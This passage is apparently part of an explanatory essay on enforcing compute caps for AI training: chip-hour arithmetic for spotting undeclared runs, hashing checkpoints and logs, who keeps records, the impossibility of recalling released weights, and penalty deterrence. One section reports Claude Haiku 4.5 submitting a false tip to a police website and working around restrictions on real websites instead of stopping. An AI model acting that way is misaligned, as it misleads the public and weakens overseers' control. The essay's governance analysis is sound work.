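None of this exposes a run that the developer left out of its records. Inspectors need the chips' own logs to find one. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 96% of them, 288,000 chip-hours are missing. That equals 1,000 H100s running for 12 days, which is enough to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Some chips may simply have been broken or idle, and records of electricity use would help inspectors tell idle chips from busy ones.

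### Who should hold the records

A record is trustworthy only if nobody can change it after an inspector becomes suspicious. WADA discovered the deletions in the Moscow laboratory's database by comparing it with an earlier copy from a whistleblower. AI inspectors could get similar protection without waiting for an insider. A standard computer function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A developer could deposit a hash of each checkpoint and log on the day the file was made. If the file the developer handed over years later did not match the deposited hash, inspectors would know that somebody had altered it.

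Scher mentions a software version of this, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code that auditors can examine later. A hash can show that a file has changed, but unlike the whistleblower's copy, it cannot show what the original contained or whether the original was true when the developer made it. Inspectors would still need to rerun parts of the training and compare the logs with electricity bills, chip purchases and released products.

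The best arrangement is probably for the developer to keep the files and for several outside parties, including rival governments, to keep the hashes. A hash reveals nothing useful about a model, so sharing it carries little risk. Sharing the files would be riskier because they contain the model itself and the methods used to train it. Under MIRI's draft, both the American and Chinese governments would see any files that the technical body held. A central archive of the world's most capable models would also be an obvious target for theft.

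A developer that keeps the files can destroy them, so losing a record without a good explanation would itself have to count as a violation, as refusing to give a sample does in sport. The parties would also have to agree on how long to keep checkpoints, which, unlike stored urine, are not used up by testing.

### Two months to find a false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead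 of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These were mistakes by a model, and no company was trying to hide a breach of a limit. That makes the delay more worrying, because Anthropic had access to its own systems and strong reasons to find out what Claude was doing. An outside inspector looking for something a developer was hiding would probably need longer. Two months is short compared with the years Olympic retests take, but 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's cap about five times in that period.

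### A model that nobody can recall

When a retest exposes a doper, the IOC can at least give the medal to someone else. AI inspectors may have no equivalent remedy. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a thief has stolen them, anyone who has them can run the model and make more copies. Proving that the developer broke a capability limit does not remove those copies.

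A developer can recall a model while it still controls access. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models in June 2026 because its customers did not have the weights. A late discovery is therefore less serious for a model that has never left the developer's systems, provided that it has not already caused harm or been stolen. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The methods behind a model are even harder to take back, since an important training idea may be short enough for a researcher to remember.

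Even when proof comes late, it can still support penalties, and the prospect of a penalty deters people who expect to still have something to lose by then. AI companies usually hope to stay in business for longer than an athlete's career lasts, and their managers and researchers could lose their careers and their freedom. Scher expects a criminal ban to reduce work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

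The penalty would have to be large. Suppose that a violation would earn a company $100 million, that inspectors have a 50% chance of proving it, and that proof takes two years. If the company discounts a loss by 20% for each year of delay, as the athlete in the retest example did, the violation stops being worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds

$100 million / (0.5 × 0.8^2) ≈ $313 million

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The fine alone would not deter the company, but a damaged reputation or lost customers might cost it much more.

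The prospect of being caught later will do least to deter a government or company that expects the forbidden model to put it beyond punishment. A company close to bankruptcy may also care little, like an athlete about to retire. To stop such developers, inspectors would have to find the training run before it finished, or at least before anyone could copy the model.
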